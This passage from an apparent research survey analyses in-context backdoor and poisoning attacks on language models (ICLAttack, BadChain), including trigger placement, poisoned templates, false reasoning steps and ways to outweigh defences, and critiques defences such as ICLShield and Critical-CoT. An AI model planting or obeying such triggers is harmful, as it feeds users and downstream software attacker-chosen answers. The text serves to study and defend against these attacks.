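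Other papers call an example poisoned when an attacker has altered it so that the model gets an ordinary query wrong. Two papers from 2023, *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-context Learning* and *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, use the term this way. In *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, He, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a related attack, ICLPoison, which searches for small changes to the text of the examples that disturb the model's internal representations. The queries in these attacks contain no trigger, so the model cannot learn to respond to one. These are adversarial attacks delivered through the prompt, and their success rates are not evidence about backdoors.

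### Prompts with half or all of the examples poisoned

*DecodingTrust* tested backdoors with 16 demonstrations. The attacker poisoned 8 picked from the whole set, 8 from a single category, or all 16, and gave each poisoned demonstration the target label even when it was wrong.

The category of the reviews the attacker poisons matters because a triggered negative review labelled "negative" is still labelled correctly, as the table above shows. If all eight poisoned examples are positive reviews, each one contradicts honest classification. If the attacker picks from the whole set, some of the poisoned examples are probably negative already and add less evidence for the backdoor. Poisoning all 16 leaves no example that could rule out always answering "negative".

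Zhao and colleagues re-ran the *DecodingTrust* attack, which adds a malicious instruction to the poisoned examples, on three open models from the research group EleutherAI. The ASR on the SST-2 film reviews was 89% to 91%. Liu and colleagues included a version in ELBA-Bench with a trigger word, an instruction and half of the demonstrations poisoned. The next table compares this version with two simpler attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. One uses an instruction that states the trigger rule, and the other, Zhao and colleagues' ICLAttack, uses only poisoned demonstrations. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR.

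| Dataset | Demonstrations only (ICLAttack) | Instruction and demonstrations (*DecodingTrust*) | Instruction rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87.00% / 43.50% | 89.50% / 92.25% | 83.50% / 100% |
| SMS | 56.75% / 74.00% | 80.25% / 74.50% | 79.50% / 100% |
| DBpedia | 79.57% / 10.64% | 74.57% / 10.36% | 72.93% / 50.43% |
| AGNews | 88.88% / 22.50% | 91.13% / 27.13% | 79.00% / 97.60% |

The combined attack had a lower ASR but higher clean accuracy than the instruction rule on all four datasets. On the 13-billion-parameter version, its ASR was again lower on all four, but its clean accuracy was no longer consistently higher, differing by at most 1.5 points in either direction. These results do not support ELBA-Bench's claim that combining attack prompts with clean and adversarial demonstrations raises attack success, at least for classification. The two attacks may word their instructions differently,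 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the demonstrations.

The combination did better on question answering with retrieved documents, where it beat the instruction rule in 22 of 24 model-dataset pairs. Both exceptions were on Claude 3. This count excludes the row for the largest Vicuna, which duplicates another row. The results support only the part of the claim about attack success, because there are no figures for accuracy on clean questions.

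### Poisoned examples with correct labels

ICLAttack adds its trigger, the sentence "I watched this 3D movie", to the end of several negative examples without changing their labels. The prompt has about 12 examples, of which four to six are poisoned. Checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack, but the trigger looks out of place in one published example, where it follows a remark about a dirty hotel.

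Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on open models with between 1.3 billion and 180 billion parameters, counting ASR only on inputs outside the target class. On SST-2, average ASR across five sizes of OPT, a family of open models from Meta, was 94.25%. Average clean accuracy was 91.69%, compared with 91.30% for clean prompts. When the prompt contained only clean demonstrations, the trigger had almost no effect, and the three smallest OPT models labelled between 0.99% and 2.64% of triggered positive reviews as negative. Nearly all of the attack's success therefore came from the rule planted by the poisoned examples, which few studies in this field show so clearly.

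The results were less convincing on OLID, a set of tweets labelled as offensive or not, where the ASR was 100% on all five OPT models. The published percentages fit a test set of 858 tweets, 239 of them offensive. A model that answered "not offensive" every time would have an accuracy of 619/858, or 72.14%, and an ASR of 100%. The unattacked 1.3-billion-parameter OPT had exactly that accuracy, so it may have been giving that answer to almost every tweet before the attack. Zhao and colleagues do not report how often the unattacked models mislabelled offensive tweets, so the 100% ASRs are weak evidence that the attack worked.

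The attack's success is surprising because all of its examples agree with the rule "judge the review", so the prompt contains no case in which the trigger overrides the evidence. The most likely explanation is that the model copies a surface pattern in the text. Several examples end with the same sentence followed by a negative label, and the query also ends with that sentence.

Zhao and colleagues' tests of the trigger's position fit this explanation. On the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, the ASR was 99.78% with the trigger sentence at the end of each text, 36.19% at the beginning and 19.80% at a random position. Across the five OPT models, ASR averaged about 52% with a rare word at the end as the trigger and 71.73% with a fixed sentence structure. ASR also depended on the number of poisoned examples, staying above 90% once there were more than four.

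A second version of ICLAttack poisons the template, the few words that connect each text to its label, such as "It was". The attacker changes these words in some negative examples and after the user's query, but leaves the query itself unchanged. This version had an average attack success rate of 96.03% on the same five models, with a clean accuracy of 90.67%.

That accuracy must come from queries in the ordinary template, since a model that labels 96% of positive reviews negative cannot be right much more than half the time. An application that always used the altered template would give visibly bad answers. To stay hidden, the attacker has to use the altered template only for chosen queries, which requires control of the application while it is running.

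Clean accuracy usually stayed within two or three points of normal, but it sometimes fell further. Poisoned examples cut the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-NEO's accuracy on SST-2 from 78.36% to 72.93%. The poisoned template cut the 2.7-billion-parameter version's accuracy on AGNews from 69.50% to 61.70%.

For Falcon, another family of open models, the ASR of poisoned examples on SST-2 fell as the models grew, from 96.15% at 7 billion parameters to 93.51% at 40 billion and 86.58% at 180 billion. The OPT results show no such decline.

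Attackers can also optimise the examples, much as GBTL optimises a trigger token. *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024) iteratively improves poisoned demonstrations for models that direct agents such as robots. Zhao and colleagues chose their examples without such a search, and they list the attack's dependence on the choice of examples as a limitation.

### Why ELBA-Bench found so little effect

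ELBA-Bench's ASR for ICLAttack on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model was 43.50% on SST-2 and 10.64% on DBpedia. Different ways of counting cannot explain the gap between these results and those of Zhao and colleagues. As ELBA-Bench appears to count ASR, an attack with no effect would score about 50% on SST-2 and 7% on DBpedia. After correcting for class balance, the attack changed only about 4% of DBpedia examples from other classes to the target class. The SST-2 score is below the no-effect level, so it is no evidence that the trigger had any effect.

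The 74% ASR on SMS messages is also weak evidence. Clean accuracy was only 56.75%, so the model may have been labelling most messages legitimate, which was the target label.

Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) re-ran the attack in *ICLShield* before testing a defence against it. Three of them also co-wrote ELBA-Bench. The table gives the ASR on SST-2 in all three papers.

| Model | Zhao and colleagues | Ren and colleagues | ELBA-Bench |
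|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NEO 2.7B | 97.91% | 33.66% | not tested |
| GPT-J 6B | 98.35% | 71.73% | not tested |
| OPT 6.7B | 99.78% | 99.78% | not tested |
| Falcon 7B | 96.15% | not tested | 39.20% (Instruct version) |
| Llama 2 7B | not tested | 93.26% | 43.50% (Chat version) |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 7.16% | not reported |

The type of model is probably the main reason for the gap. Zhao and colleagues mostly tested base models, which are trained only to continue text, while ELBA-Bench tested chat and instruct versions, which are also trained to follow instructions. The table includes both kinds of Falcon and Llama 2, and for each model the ASR is more than 49 points lower in the version trained to follow instructions. The attack also barely worked on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, succeeding 6.86% of the time on GPT-3.5.

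If ICLAttack depends on copying a surface pattern, it makes sense that a model trained to carry out the stated task resists it better. Instruction attacks show roughly the reverse, with such models being more vulnerable. An attack that states the trigger rule succeeded 42.13% of the time on the smallest GPT-NEO in Zhao and colleagues' tests, while a similar attack succeeded every time on Llama 2's chat version in ELBA-Bench.

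Instruction training cannot account for every difference in the table. The first two rows cover the same models and use the same definition of ASR, but one result fell by 64 points when another group repeated it. The choice of demonstrations may explain the drop. The OPT figures match to two decimal places in both clean accuracy and ASR, so they are probably one result reported twice.

ELBA-Bench also does not state where it put the trigger or how many demonstrations it used for classification. In the original tests, the attack lost most of its success when the trigger was anywhere but at the end. DBpedia has 14 classes, so a prompt with 12 examples could not show every class. Zhao and colleagues never tested DBpedia, and ELBA-Bench's figure does not contradict any published success on it.

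### A formula for the balance

Ren and colleagues propose a theory of how the mix of examples determines the outcome. Their dual-learning hypothesis holds that a model learns two concepts from a poisoned prompt, the honest task $\theta_1$ and the attack $\theta_2$, and that its answer is a weighted mixture of the two:

$$P(y\mid S,\hat{x}) = P(y\mid \hat{x},\theta_1)\,P(\theta_1\mid S,\hat{x}) + P(y\mid \hat{x},\theta_2)\,P(\theta_2\mid S,\hat{x})$$

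Here $S$ is the set of demonstrations, $\hat{x}$ is a query with the trigger, and $P(\theta_1\mid S,\hat{x})$ is the weight the model puts on the honest task after reading both. Suppose that the honest concept always gives the correct answer and the attack concept always gives the target output. The probability of a successful attack is then the attack's share of the weight:

$$\frac{P(\theta_2\mid S,\hat{x})}{P(\theta_1\mid S,\hat{x})+P(\theta_2\mid S,\hat{x})} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{P(\theta_1\mid S,\hat{x})}{P(\theta_2\mid S,\hat{x})}+1}$$

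Ren and colleagues next argue that the query can be dropped, leaving a bound that depends only on the demonstrations:

$$\text{attack success probability} \le \frac{1}{r+1},\qquad r=\frac{P(\theta_1\mid S)}{P(\theta_2\mid S)}$$

They call $r$ the concept preference ratio. A high $r$ means that the demonstrations favour the honest task. By Bayes' theorem, the weight on a concept after reading the examples is proportional to its weight beforehand multiplied by the probability it gives to each example's label. With $m$ poisoned and $n$ clean examples,

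$$r \propto \frac{P(\theta_1)}{P(\theta_2)}\cdot\left(\frac{P(y_t\mid \hat{x},\theta_1)}{P(y_t\mid \hat{x},\theta_2)}\right)^{m}\cdot\left(\frac{P(y_{gt}\mid x,\theta_1)}{P(y_{gt}\mid x,\theta_2)}\right)^{n}$$

where $y_t$ is the target output and $y_{gt}$ the correct answer. The prior ratio measures how much the model favoured the honest task before it read any examples. The poisoned factor is normally below 1, since the attack concept predicts the labels of poisoned examples better, and the clean factor is normally above 1.

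In an example with invented numbers, the prior ratio is 2, each poisoned example contributes a factor of 0.5 and each clean example a factor of 1.25. If we treat the proportionality as an equality, four poisoned examples contribute $0.5^4 = 0.0625$, so with $n$ clean examples $r = 2\times 0.0625\times 1.25^n = 0.125\times 1.25^n$.

| Clean examples ($n$) | $1.25^n$ | $r$ | Bound $1/(r+1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
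| 0 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 2.44 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 5.96 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 12 | 14.55 | 1.82 | 0.35 |

Each poisoned example halves $r$, and it takes slightly more than three clean ones to restore $r$. The attacker therefore has to balance two risks when choosing $n$. With no clean examples, the model may give the target output for every query, but with too many, the honest task outweighs the attack and the model answers triggered queries correctly as well.

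### How far to trust the formula

The proof establishes only a proportionality, with an unknown constant in front of the product, so the table's numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect. The constant is unknown partly because the derivation accounts for how well each concept predicts the labels but not the texts, and a text ending in the trigger might itself be evidence for the attack concept.

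The bound itself has a weaker basis. The proof assumes that the weights on the two concepts are independent, but in a mixture of exactly two concepts the weights add up to 1, so one determines the other. The proof also works with the ratio averaged over many queries, which does not limit the success probability on each one.

For example, suppose the model puts all its weight on the attack for one query and 20% for another, an average of 60%. Ren and colleagues assume that this average equals the weight on the attack given the demonstrations alone, so $r = 0.4/0.6$ and the bound is 0.6. The attack on the first query succeeds with probability 1, which exceeds the bound. Under these assumptions, $1/(r+1)$ is the average success probability over queries, and the probability for an individual query can be higher or lower.

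The theory also fits ICLAttack poorly, even though most of the paper's tests use that attack. ICLAttack's poisoned examples are negative reviews with the correct label, so both concepts predict that label with certainty, and the poisoned factor is 1. The number of poisoned examples should therefore have no effect, but Zhao and colleagues found that the attack success rate rises quickly with it. If the labels are wrong, the honest concept gives them a probability of zero under the same assumption of certainty, so the factor is 0 and the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. The factor can take intermediate values such as 0.5 only if the model is less than certain.

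Ren and colleagues support the hypothesis with a test on the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model. Its output probabilities were similar whether the prompt contained poisoned demonstrations or plain instructions for the task and the trigger rule. This suggests that poisoned examples can act like a stated rule, but it does not show that the model represents the task and the attack as separate concepts.

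Regardless of these details, clean examples should weaken the attack as long as each one makes the honest task more plausible.

### Defending with more clean examples

ICLShield turns this prediction into a defence. The defender usually cannot identify or remove the poisoned examples, but can add clean ones. The method selects them from a trusted dataset by two criteria, half by each:

- **Similarity.** The program picks clean examples whose embeddings are closest to that of the suspect prompt. Since the defender does not know the trigger, the prompt stands in for it. Clean examples that resemble the trigger should count most strongly against the attack concept.
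- **Confidence.** The program picks clean examples that the model, reading the suspect prompt, already labels correctly with the highest probability.

Ren and colleagues tested ICLShield on eleven open models, against ICLAttack on classification and free-form writing tasks and against BadChain on reasoning tasks. They compared it with ONION, which deletes odd words, and with back-translation, which translates the input into another language and back to break up the trigger. ICLShield lowered the ASR by an average of 29.14 points, compared with 3.47 for ONION and 3.06 for back-translation. The table gives some of the results against ICLAttack.

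| Model and dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NEO 1.3B, SST-2 | 92.19% | 35.97% | 78.25% | 77.32% |
| GPT-J 6B, SST-2 | 71.73% | 19.58% | 89.84% | 83.14% |
| Llama 2 7B, SST-2 | 93.26% | 33.11% | 92.63% | 93.39% |
| OPT 66B, SST-2 | 100.00% | 76.35% | 87.64% | 68.59% |
| GPT-NEO 2.7B, AGNews | 97.03% | 9.33% | 69.30% | 53.80% |
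| GPT-NEOX 20B, AGNews | 20.37% | 9.29% | 69.10% | 51.90% |

ICLShield reduced accuracy by an average of 4.1 points on SST-2 and 12.2 points on AGNews across the four EleutherAI models, more than expected from the theory that clean examples protect accuracy. For GPT-NEOX on AGNews, accuracy fell by 17 points and attack success by 11. Clean examples protect accuracy only if they represent the task well. One possible cause of the loss is that the added examples favoured some labels over others, because neither criterion keeps the classes balanced.

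Zhao and colleagues had earlier tested a defence that adds task-relevant demonstrations without ICLShield's selection. On the five smaller OPT models, it lowered the average ASR from 94.25% to 83.67% and slightly raised clean accuracy. The two papers have identical undefended results for the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT, so the defences can be compared directly on that model. The ASR was 99.23% and accuracy was 93.14% with the earlier defence, compared with 30.36% and 86.33% with ICLShield.

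The gap between the defences may reflect the number of added examples more than how they were chosen. On the smallest GPT-NEO, the similarity criterion alone reduced the ASR from 92.19% to 43.89%, the confidence criterion alone to 38.50%, and the two together to 35.97%. Random clean examples left an ASR of about 45%, 9.20 points higher than the full method, so most of the protection on this model came from adding clean examples of any kind. Ren and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off after about six examples.

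In the writing tests, the attacker tried to make a model refuse requests that contained the trigger. ICLShield cut the average refusal rate for these requests from 55.35% to 10.50% across the four EleutherAI models. Without the defence, the poisoned demonstrations also made the models refuse 32.39% of requests that lacked the trigger, so much of the attack's effect was a general tendency to refuse, which ICLShield also reduced.

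Ren and colleagues also report relative reductions in attack success rate of 46.15% on SST-2 and 84.85% on AGNews for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and conclude that the defence could transfer to closed models. The attack had succeeded on at most 11.78% of inputs before the defence, so the absolute reductions were small.

The defence works only if the defender can add examples to the prompt. A company that uses a shared set of examples can add its own clean ones, but a user of Zhao and colleagues' malicious spam filter cannot. The published tests keep the attack fixed while the defender adds examples. An attacker who expects the defence could add more poisoned examples, and by the formula, each of those would cancel about three of the defender's in the worked example.

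## Poisoned reasoning steps in worked examples

ICLAttack's poisoned demonstrations pair a text with a label, and a model can copy that pattern without reasoning. An arithmetic problem is harder to corrupt this way, because the model works out its own answer, and the attacker's answer does not follow from that reasoning. When Xiang and colleagues tried the *DecodingTrust* attack on six reasoning datasets, its attack success rate never exceeded 18.3%. Their attack, *BadChain*, adds a false step to the reasoning in the demonstrations.

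### A false step before the answer

In chain-of-thought prompting, the demonstrations include the intermediate steps of each solution, and the model imitates them on a new question. BadChain turns some of these demonstrations into

$$\tilde{d} = [\,q\oplus\tau,\ x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(M)},\ x^{*},\ \tilde{a}\,]$$

where $q$ is the question, $\tau$ the trigger and $x^{(1)}$ to $x^{(M)}$ the honest steps. The false step is $x^{*}$, and $\tilde{a}$ is the answer that follows from it.

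Suppose the question in a worked example is how many lamps a shop has left after selling 4 of its 12. The correct working is 12 − 4 = 8. In the poisoned version, the question ends in an odd phrase, and the working has an extra line that repeats the phrase and multiplies 8 by 2.1, giving 16.8. The user then asks how many books remain after a library lends 10 of its 30, with the same phrase at the end of the question. The model correctly works out 20, adds the extra line, and answers 42. Without the phrase, it should answer 20.

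In Xiang and colleagues' attack, the false step multiplies the answer by 2.1 in three sets of mathematics problems. For multiple-choice questions, it shifts the answer to the next letter, and for yes/no questions it reverses the answer. In the sixth task, which asks the model to join the last letters of several words, it reverses the order of the joined letters.

The attack depends on the false step. With a non-word trigger, GPT-4 gave the attacker's answer to 89.0% of GSM8K problems. This fell to 4.8% when the poisoned examples kept the honest working and the false answer but left out the step between them. Xiang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 what the trigger meant. With the false step in the examples, it usually described the trigger as a signal to multiply by 2.1, and without the step it described the trigger as having no significant role. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak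 evidence, but here it agrees with the success rates.

The false step is visible in the answer, and some of the results are absurd, such as 10.5 cars in a car park. Xiang and colleagues argue that people may not check the working if the problem is too hard for them, if software uses the answer directly, or if there are thousands of answers.

### Two measures of success

On reasoning tasks, ASR counts the responses that contain the false step, and ASRt those that end in the attacker's answer. The two differ because a model can copy the false step after making a mistake earlier in the working. If it wrongly calculates that 30 − 10 is 10, it will answer 21 instead of 42, which counts towards ASR but not ASRt. Roughly,

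$$\text{ASRt}\approx\Pr(\text{false step})\times\Pr(\text{correct working}\mid\text{false step})$$

On GSM8K, with a phrase as the trigger, GPT-4's ASR was 99.7% and its accuracy without an attack was 91.2%. Their product is 90.9%, close to the measured ASRt of 90.3%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the same calculation gives 68.1%, but ASRt was only 47.7%. The extra multiplication may cause errors when the correct answer is hard to multiply. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an ASR of 89.1% on MATH but an ASRt of 6.7%, so it usually included the attacker's reasoning step but seldom did the mathematics correctly.

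ASRt has a different weakness on yes/no questions. The attacker's answer is the wrong one, so a model that errs on a quarter of the questions has an ASRt of about 25% even without a backdoor. In Xiang and colleagues' test of the simpler *DecodingTrust* attack on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require background knowledge, GPT-4 never wrote the false step. Its ASRt was still 25.3%, almost exactly its error rate on clean questions.

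### How many examples to poison, and with which trigger

Xiang and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples for GPT-4 on each dataset, running 20 trials of 20 questions at each setting. The attack success rate generally rose with the share of poisoned examples, while clean accuracy eventually fell to near zero. In their main GPT-4 experiments, they poisoned four of eight examples on GSM8K and five of six on StrategyQA.

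CSQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, was the exception. The attack success rate dropped when four or five of the seven examples were poisoned, then recovered with more. The drop was traced to the first example by replacing the examples one at a time, and it did not occur with a completely different set. An attack that depends this much on one example may behave differently when another group repeats it with its own prompt.

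They used two kinds of trigger. One was a short string of symbols resembling a face. For the other, they asked a language model for a rare phrase of two to five words that would not change the answers to the questions. They describe this as one step of optimisation, but the search computes no loss, so the phrase is not optimised in the way GBTL's trigger is. The phrase had no consistent advantage over the symbols. The table gives results on GSM8K.

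| Model | ASR, symbols | ASR, phrase | Clean accuracy, symbols | Clean accuracy, phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 65.7% | 83.2% | 45.8% | 30.5% |
| PaLM 2 | 89.1% | 74.2% | 58.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.2% | 77.8% | 69.0% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4 | 97.0% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 91.1% |

On some tasks, the trigger's position mattered more than its wording. The examples had the trigger at the end of each question. When the new question had it in the middle, GPT-4's ASR on GSM8K fell from 97.0% to 6.0%. On StrategyQA, the ASR was 100% with the trigger in the middle or at the beginning.

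### The loss of clean accuracy in ELBA-Bench

Liu and colleagues ran BadChain on reasoning tasks as part of ELBA-Bench. They call it more potent than the alternatives, but their results table for these tasks includes no other attack. The table below shows their figures for two datasets, with accuracy on clean questions before and after the attack.

| Model | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: ASR | GSM8K: ASRt | StrategyQA: accuracy | StrategyQA: ASR | StrategyQA: ASRt |
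|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57.25% → 4.58% | 79.39% | 58.02% | 67.25% → 48.47% | 90.39% | 50.66% |
| GPT-4o | 72.52% → 4.58% | 80.15% | 73.28% | 82.97% → 82.53% | 100% | 80.79% |
| Vicuna 7B | 22.90% → 1.53% | 48.09% | 8.40% | 62.45% → 63.76% | 95.63% | 53.71% |
| Vicuna 13B | 26.72% → 25.53% | 66.41% | 9.92% | 64.19% → 60.26% | 93.45% | 50.66% |
| Vicuna 33B | 35.88% → 7.63% | 63.36% | 24.43% | 69.87% → 63.76% | 99.56% | 56.33% |

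On StrategyQA, the attack had little effect on GPT-4o until the trigger appeared, which is what an attacker wants. The published percentages fit a sample of 229 questions, so the model got one fewer question right when the trigger was absent. The trigger raised its rate of wrong answers from about 17% to 81%.

GPT-3.5 included the false step in 90.39% of its responses on the same dataset, but this result is much less impressive because the trigger made no visible difference to how often the answer was wrong. After the attack, the model got 51.53% of the clean questions wrong and gave the attacker's wrong answer to 50.66% of the triggered ones.

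Liu and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy on GSM8K to the lack of any clean demonstrations. This explanation is reasonable and consistent with the formula for mixed demonstrations, but the contrast between GSM8K and StrategyQA does not establish the cause.

The datasets differ in more than the mix of poisoned and clean examples. GSM8K requires a number and StrategyQA a yes or no. In Xiang and colleagues' StrategyQA prompts, the false step states that the answer is being reversed because the trigger is in the question, while the GSM8K step only repeats the trigger and multiplies. The explicit rule may be easier to apply selectively. An ablation on one dataset would isolate the mix's effect on accuracy by replacing poisoned examples with clean ones while keeping the model, questions, trigger and false step the same.

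Xiang and colleagues ran such an ablation on GPT-4, and accuracy collapsed as the poisoned share grew, which supports Liu and colleagues. Their GPT-3.5 result does not, because clean accuracy was still 69.0% when all eight GSM8K examples were poisoned with the symbol trigger, compared with 72.2% without an attack. With no clean examples, which Liu and colleagues blame for the collapse, the two papers' results differ by more than 64 points. Different versions of GPT-3.5 or different prompts could explain the gap. A lack of clean examples probably makes a collapse more likely but does not guarantee one.

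Vicuna 13B also looks like an exception, since it lost only about a point on GSM8K. But its figure of 25.53% may be a misprint, because it is the only GSM8K percentage in the table that doesn't correspond to a whole number of problems out of 131.

In BackdoorLLM, Li and colleagues also poisoned all eight GSM8K examples and report accuracies of 0.8% to 4.0% for five Llama models. These figures seem to confirm the explanation, but they may not measure clean accuracy. On StrategyQA, accuracy under attack and ASRt add up to between 99.6% and 100% for all five models, as one would expect if both came from the same triggered questions, where every answer is either the correct one or the attacker's. If accuracy came from separate clean questions, the two would have no reason to add up to almost exactly 100%. If the GSM8K accuracies also came from triggered questions, they show only that the attack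 worked.

### Whether better reasoners are more vulnerable

All three papers conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more vulnerable to BadChain. Across six datasets and two triggers, Xiang and colleagues found an average ASR of 97.0% on GPT-4, the most accurate model they tested, and 76.6% on Llama 2, the least accurate. Liu and colleagues found that on GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had both a higher accuracy (70.99%) and a higher ASR (99.24%) than GPT-3.5.

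The pattern is much less regular across a wider set of tasks. The next table gives Li and colleagues' ASR figures. ASDiv is another set of arithmetic word problems, and Letter is the task of joining the last letters of words.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | ASDiv | CSQA | StrategyQA | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 82.5% | 39.0% | 0.9% | 21.9% | 95.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 81.1% | 15.9% | 10.3% | 88.7% | 77.3% | 26.2% |
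| Llama 2 70B | 94.7% | 45.4% | 33.1% | 12.9% | 57.3% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.4% | 27.0% | 5.0% | 68.6% | 83.8% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 99.2% | 38.9% | 22.9% | 98.9% | 96.4% | 22.7% |

From the smallest Llama 2 to the largest, ASR rose on the three mathematical datasets and fell on the other three. The claim that ASR rises with model size fits Llama 3 better, where it rose on five of the six datasets. Li and colleagues acknowledge exceptions on some tasks but base their conclusion mainly on GSM8K. They poisoned every example for that dataset, so a high ASR there could come from a model that adds the false step to everything.

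The other two papers contain counter-examples too. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, PaLM 2 had a higher average ASR than GPT-3.5, 87.1% against 85.1%, although its average accuracy without an attack was about ten points lower. On CSQA in ELBA-Bench, the two least accurate models before the attack, GPT-4o (47.54%) and Vicuna 13B (54.10%), had the highest ASRs, 63.93% and 60.66%. The other three models' ASRs were at most 21.31%. GPT-4o's accuracy before the attack is strangely low, and the poisoned prompt raised it to 73.77%, so the baseline prompt may have been poor. If so, any ranking of models by their accuracy without an attack would be less reliable.

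Even where attack success correlates with reasoning ability, that ability may not be the cause. ASRt rises with accuracy because the attacker's answer depends on correct working, so it is a weak measure of vulnerability. A high ASR requires a model to notice a pattern in the prompt and reproduce it, which is closer to following instructions than to solving problems. More capable models tend to be good at both following instructions and solving problems.

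Xiang and colleagues also cite self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over ten answers. The attack success rate was at least as high with the vote as without it in 41 of 48 comparisons. But if the false step appears in most of the ten answers, the vote will favour it without any improvement in reasoning.

The best evidence that stronger reasoning makes a model more vulnerable is the comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on GSM8K. With the symbol trigger, GPT-4 had the higher attack success rate, even though Xiang and colleagues poisoned only four of its eight examples and all eight of GPT-3.5's. Yet stronger reasoning can also protect a model. In one published case, GPT-4 recognised the trigger and calculated the attacker's answer, 126%, but rejected it because a percentage that high made no sense in the problem.

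### Critical-CoT and newer reasoning models

Truong and Le (2026), in *Critical-CoT*, tested BadChain's method on two recent open models trained to reason before answering, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, and on the much weaker 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Without an attack, accuracy was 93.9% for GPT-OSS, 97.5% for Qwen3 and 43.4% for Llama 2. With no defence, their ASRs were 81.85%, 86.7% and 83.7% respectively. Llama 2 was more than 50 points less accurate than the other two models, yet all three ASRs were within about 5 points of each other, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about better reasoners. A second table in the paper gives 86.7% for GPT-OSS on GSM8K, which does not change the comparison much.

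These results show that training a model to reason does not make it immune to these attacks. They are a limited test of long reasoning, since the published examples are school problems that the models solve in about five short steps. In one example, GPT-OSS explicitly cites the trigger phrase as a rule it must follow.

Earlier defences either missed the false step or damaged the model's own reasoning. Xiang and colleagues shuffled the steps within each example, which cut GPT-4's ASR on GSM8K from 97.0% to 37.7% but lowered its accuracy from 91.2% to 83.6%. Shuffling individual words cut the ASR to 0.4% and the accuracy to 53.5%. Chain-of-Scrutiny prompts the model to look for contradictions between its reasoning and its answer, but BadChain's answer follows from the false step, so there is no contradiction. In Truong and Le's test on GPT-OSS, the ASR was still 63.8% with this defence.

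Critical-CoT instead fine-tunes the model to recognise the attack. The training has two stages:

1. **Learning to object.** Truong and Le build poisoned prompts and give them to a clean model along with an instruction to look for suspicious steps. They then remove the instruction and train the defended model to produce the same cautious responses without it. Half of the training examples are clean.
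2. **Learning when to object.** They train the model on pairs of better and worse responses, a technique called direct preference optimisation. For a poisoned prompt, the better response ignores the false step, and for a clean prompt it answers normally without raising an alarm.

About 1,000 examples were enough to bring the ASR below 1% on all three models, while clean accuracy on GSM8K fell by at most 2.2 points. The second stage matters because GPT-OSS raised false alarms on 13.4% of clean questions after the first stage alone, compared with 1.0% after both. A model that had only the second stage flagged only 24.3% of the false steps but still answered 91.7% of the attacked questions correctly, so a model can evidently avoid copying a false step without pointing it out.

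Truong and Le also tested backdoors that an attacker had fine-tuned into the weights. Critical-CoT again cut the ASR below 1%, but GPT-OSS answered only 72.4% of triggered GSM8K questions correctly. Most of that loss came from the attacker's fine-tuning, which had already reduced the model's accuracy on clean questions to 74.4%.

The evidence that the defence works on unfamiliar attacks is weaker. Truong and Le state that their two main test triggers were absent from the defensive training, but they also list the same two as examples of the kinds of trigger they trained on. Their test of transfer between tasks provides better evidence. A GPT-OSS model trained to resist false arithmetic steps also detected 92.6% of the false steps in multiple-choice questions, although the manipulation was different. They did not test topic triggers. The defence also requires fine-tuning the model, so customers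 who can access a commercial model only through its interface cannot use it.

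## Whether triggers carry over to other datasets, tasks and models

BadChain's attack success rate on the smallest Llama 2 ranged from 0.9% to 95.0%, depending on the dataset. Liu and colleagues report that fine-tuning attacks are much steadier, with "strong cross-dataset generalization" that optimised triggers make more robust. Researchers use phrases like "cross-dataset generalization" for three different findings. Suppose an attacker has planted a working backdoor in a model that classifies film reviews and now wants to attack hotel reviews.

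- **Repeatability.** The attacker starts again, poisons a set of hotel reviews and trains a new model, and the method works a second time.
- **Trigger transfer.** The attacker keeps the trigger found on film reviews and uses it to poison the hotel reviews.
- **Backdoor transfer.** The attacker keeps the model poisoned with film reviews, trains nothing further, and adds the trigger to hotel reviews.

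Repeatability is the weakest of these findings because the attacker can refit the backdoor to the new data. Backdoor transfer is the strongest, and it matters most to an attacker who publishes a poisoned model without knowing what text its users will give it. Trigger transfer matters to an attacker who can search for a trigger on one dataset or model but has to poison another.

### Repeatability in ELBA-Bench

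The classification results in ELBA-Bench are evidence that the attacks are repeatable. The fine-tuned models scored between 96.86% and 98.00% on clean DBpedia examples, while attacks without fine-tuning scored at most 84.64%, so the fine-tuning must have used DBpedia examples. For the other datasets, it must also have used examples from the dataset being tested. The main results include no model that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on one dataset and tested on another.

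The table gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate (ASR), for the seven fine-tuning attacks. UBA comes from work on undoing a model's safety training, and TPLLM from work on malicious LoRA add-ons. Both use longer triggers than BadNets and GBTL, which use single tokens.

| Model | Dataset | BadNets | GBTL | CBA | UBA | TPLLM | VPI | Instruction trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
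| Llama 2 7B | SST-2 | 93.75 / 51.50 | 93.25 / 100 | 92.50 / 55.25 | 92.50 / 81.50 | 92.25 / 57.75 | 92.75 / 81.50 | 93.00 / 100 |
| Llama 2 7B | SMS | 95.75 / 54.00 | 54.75 / 100 | 96.00 / 95.00 | 68.00 / 100 | 94.50 / 100 | 92.75 / 80.25 | 97.25 / 100 |
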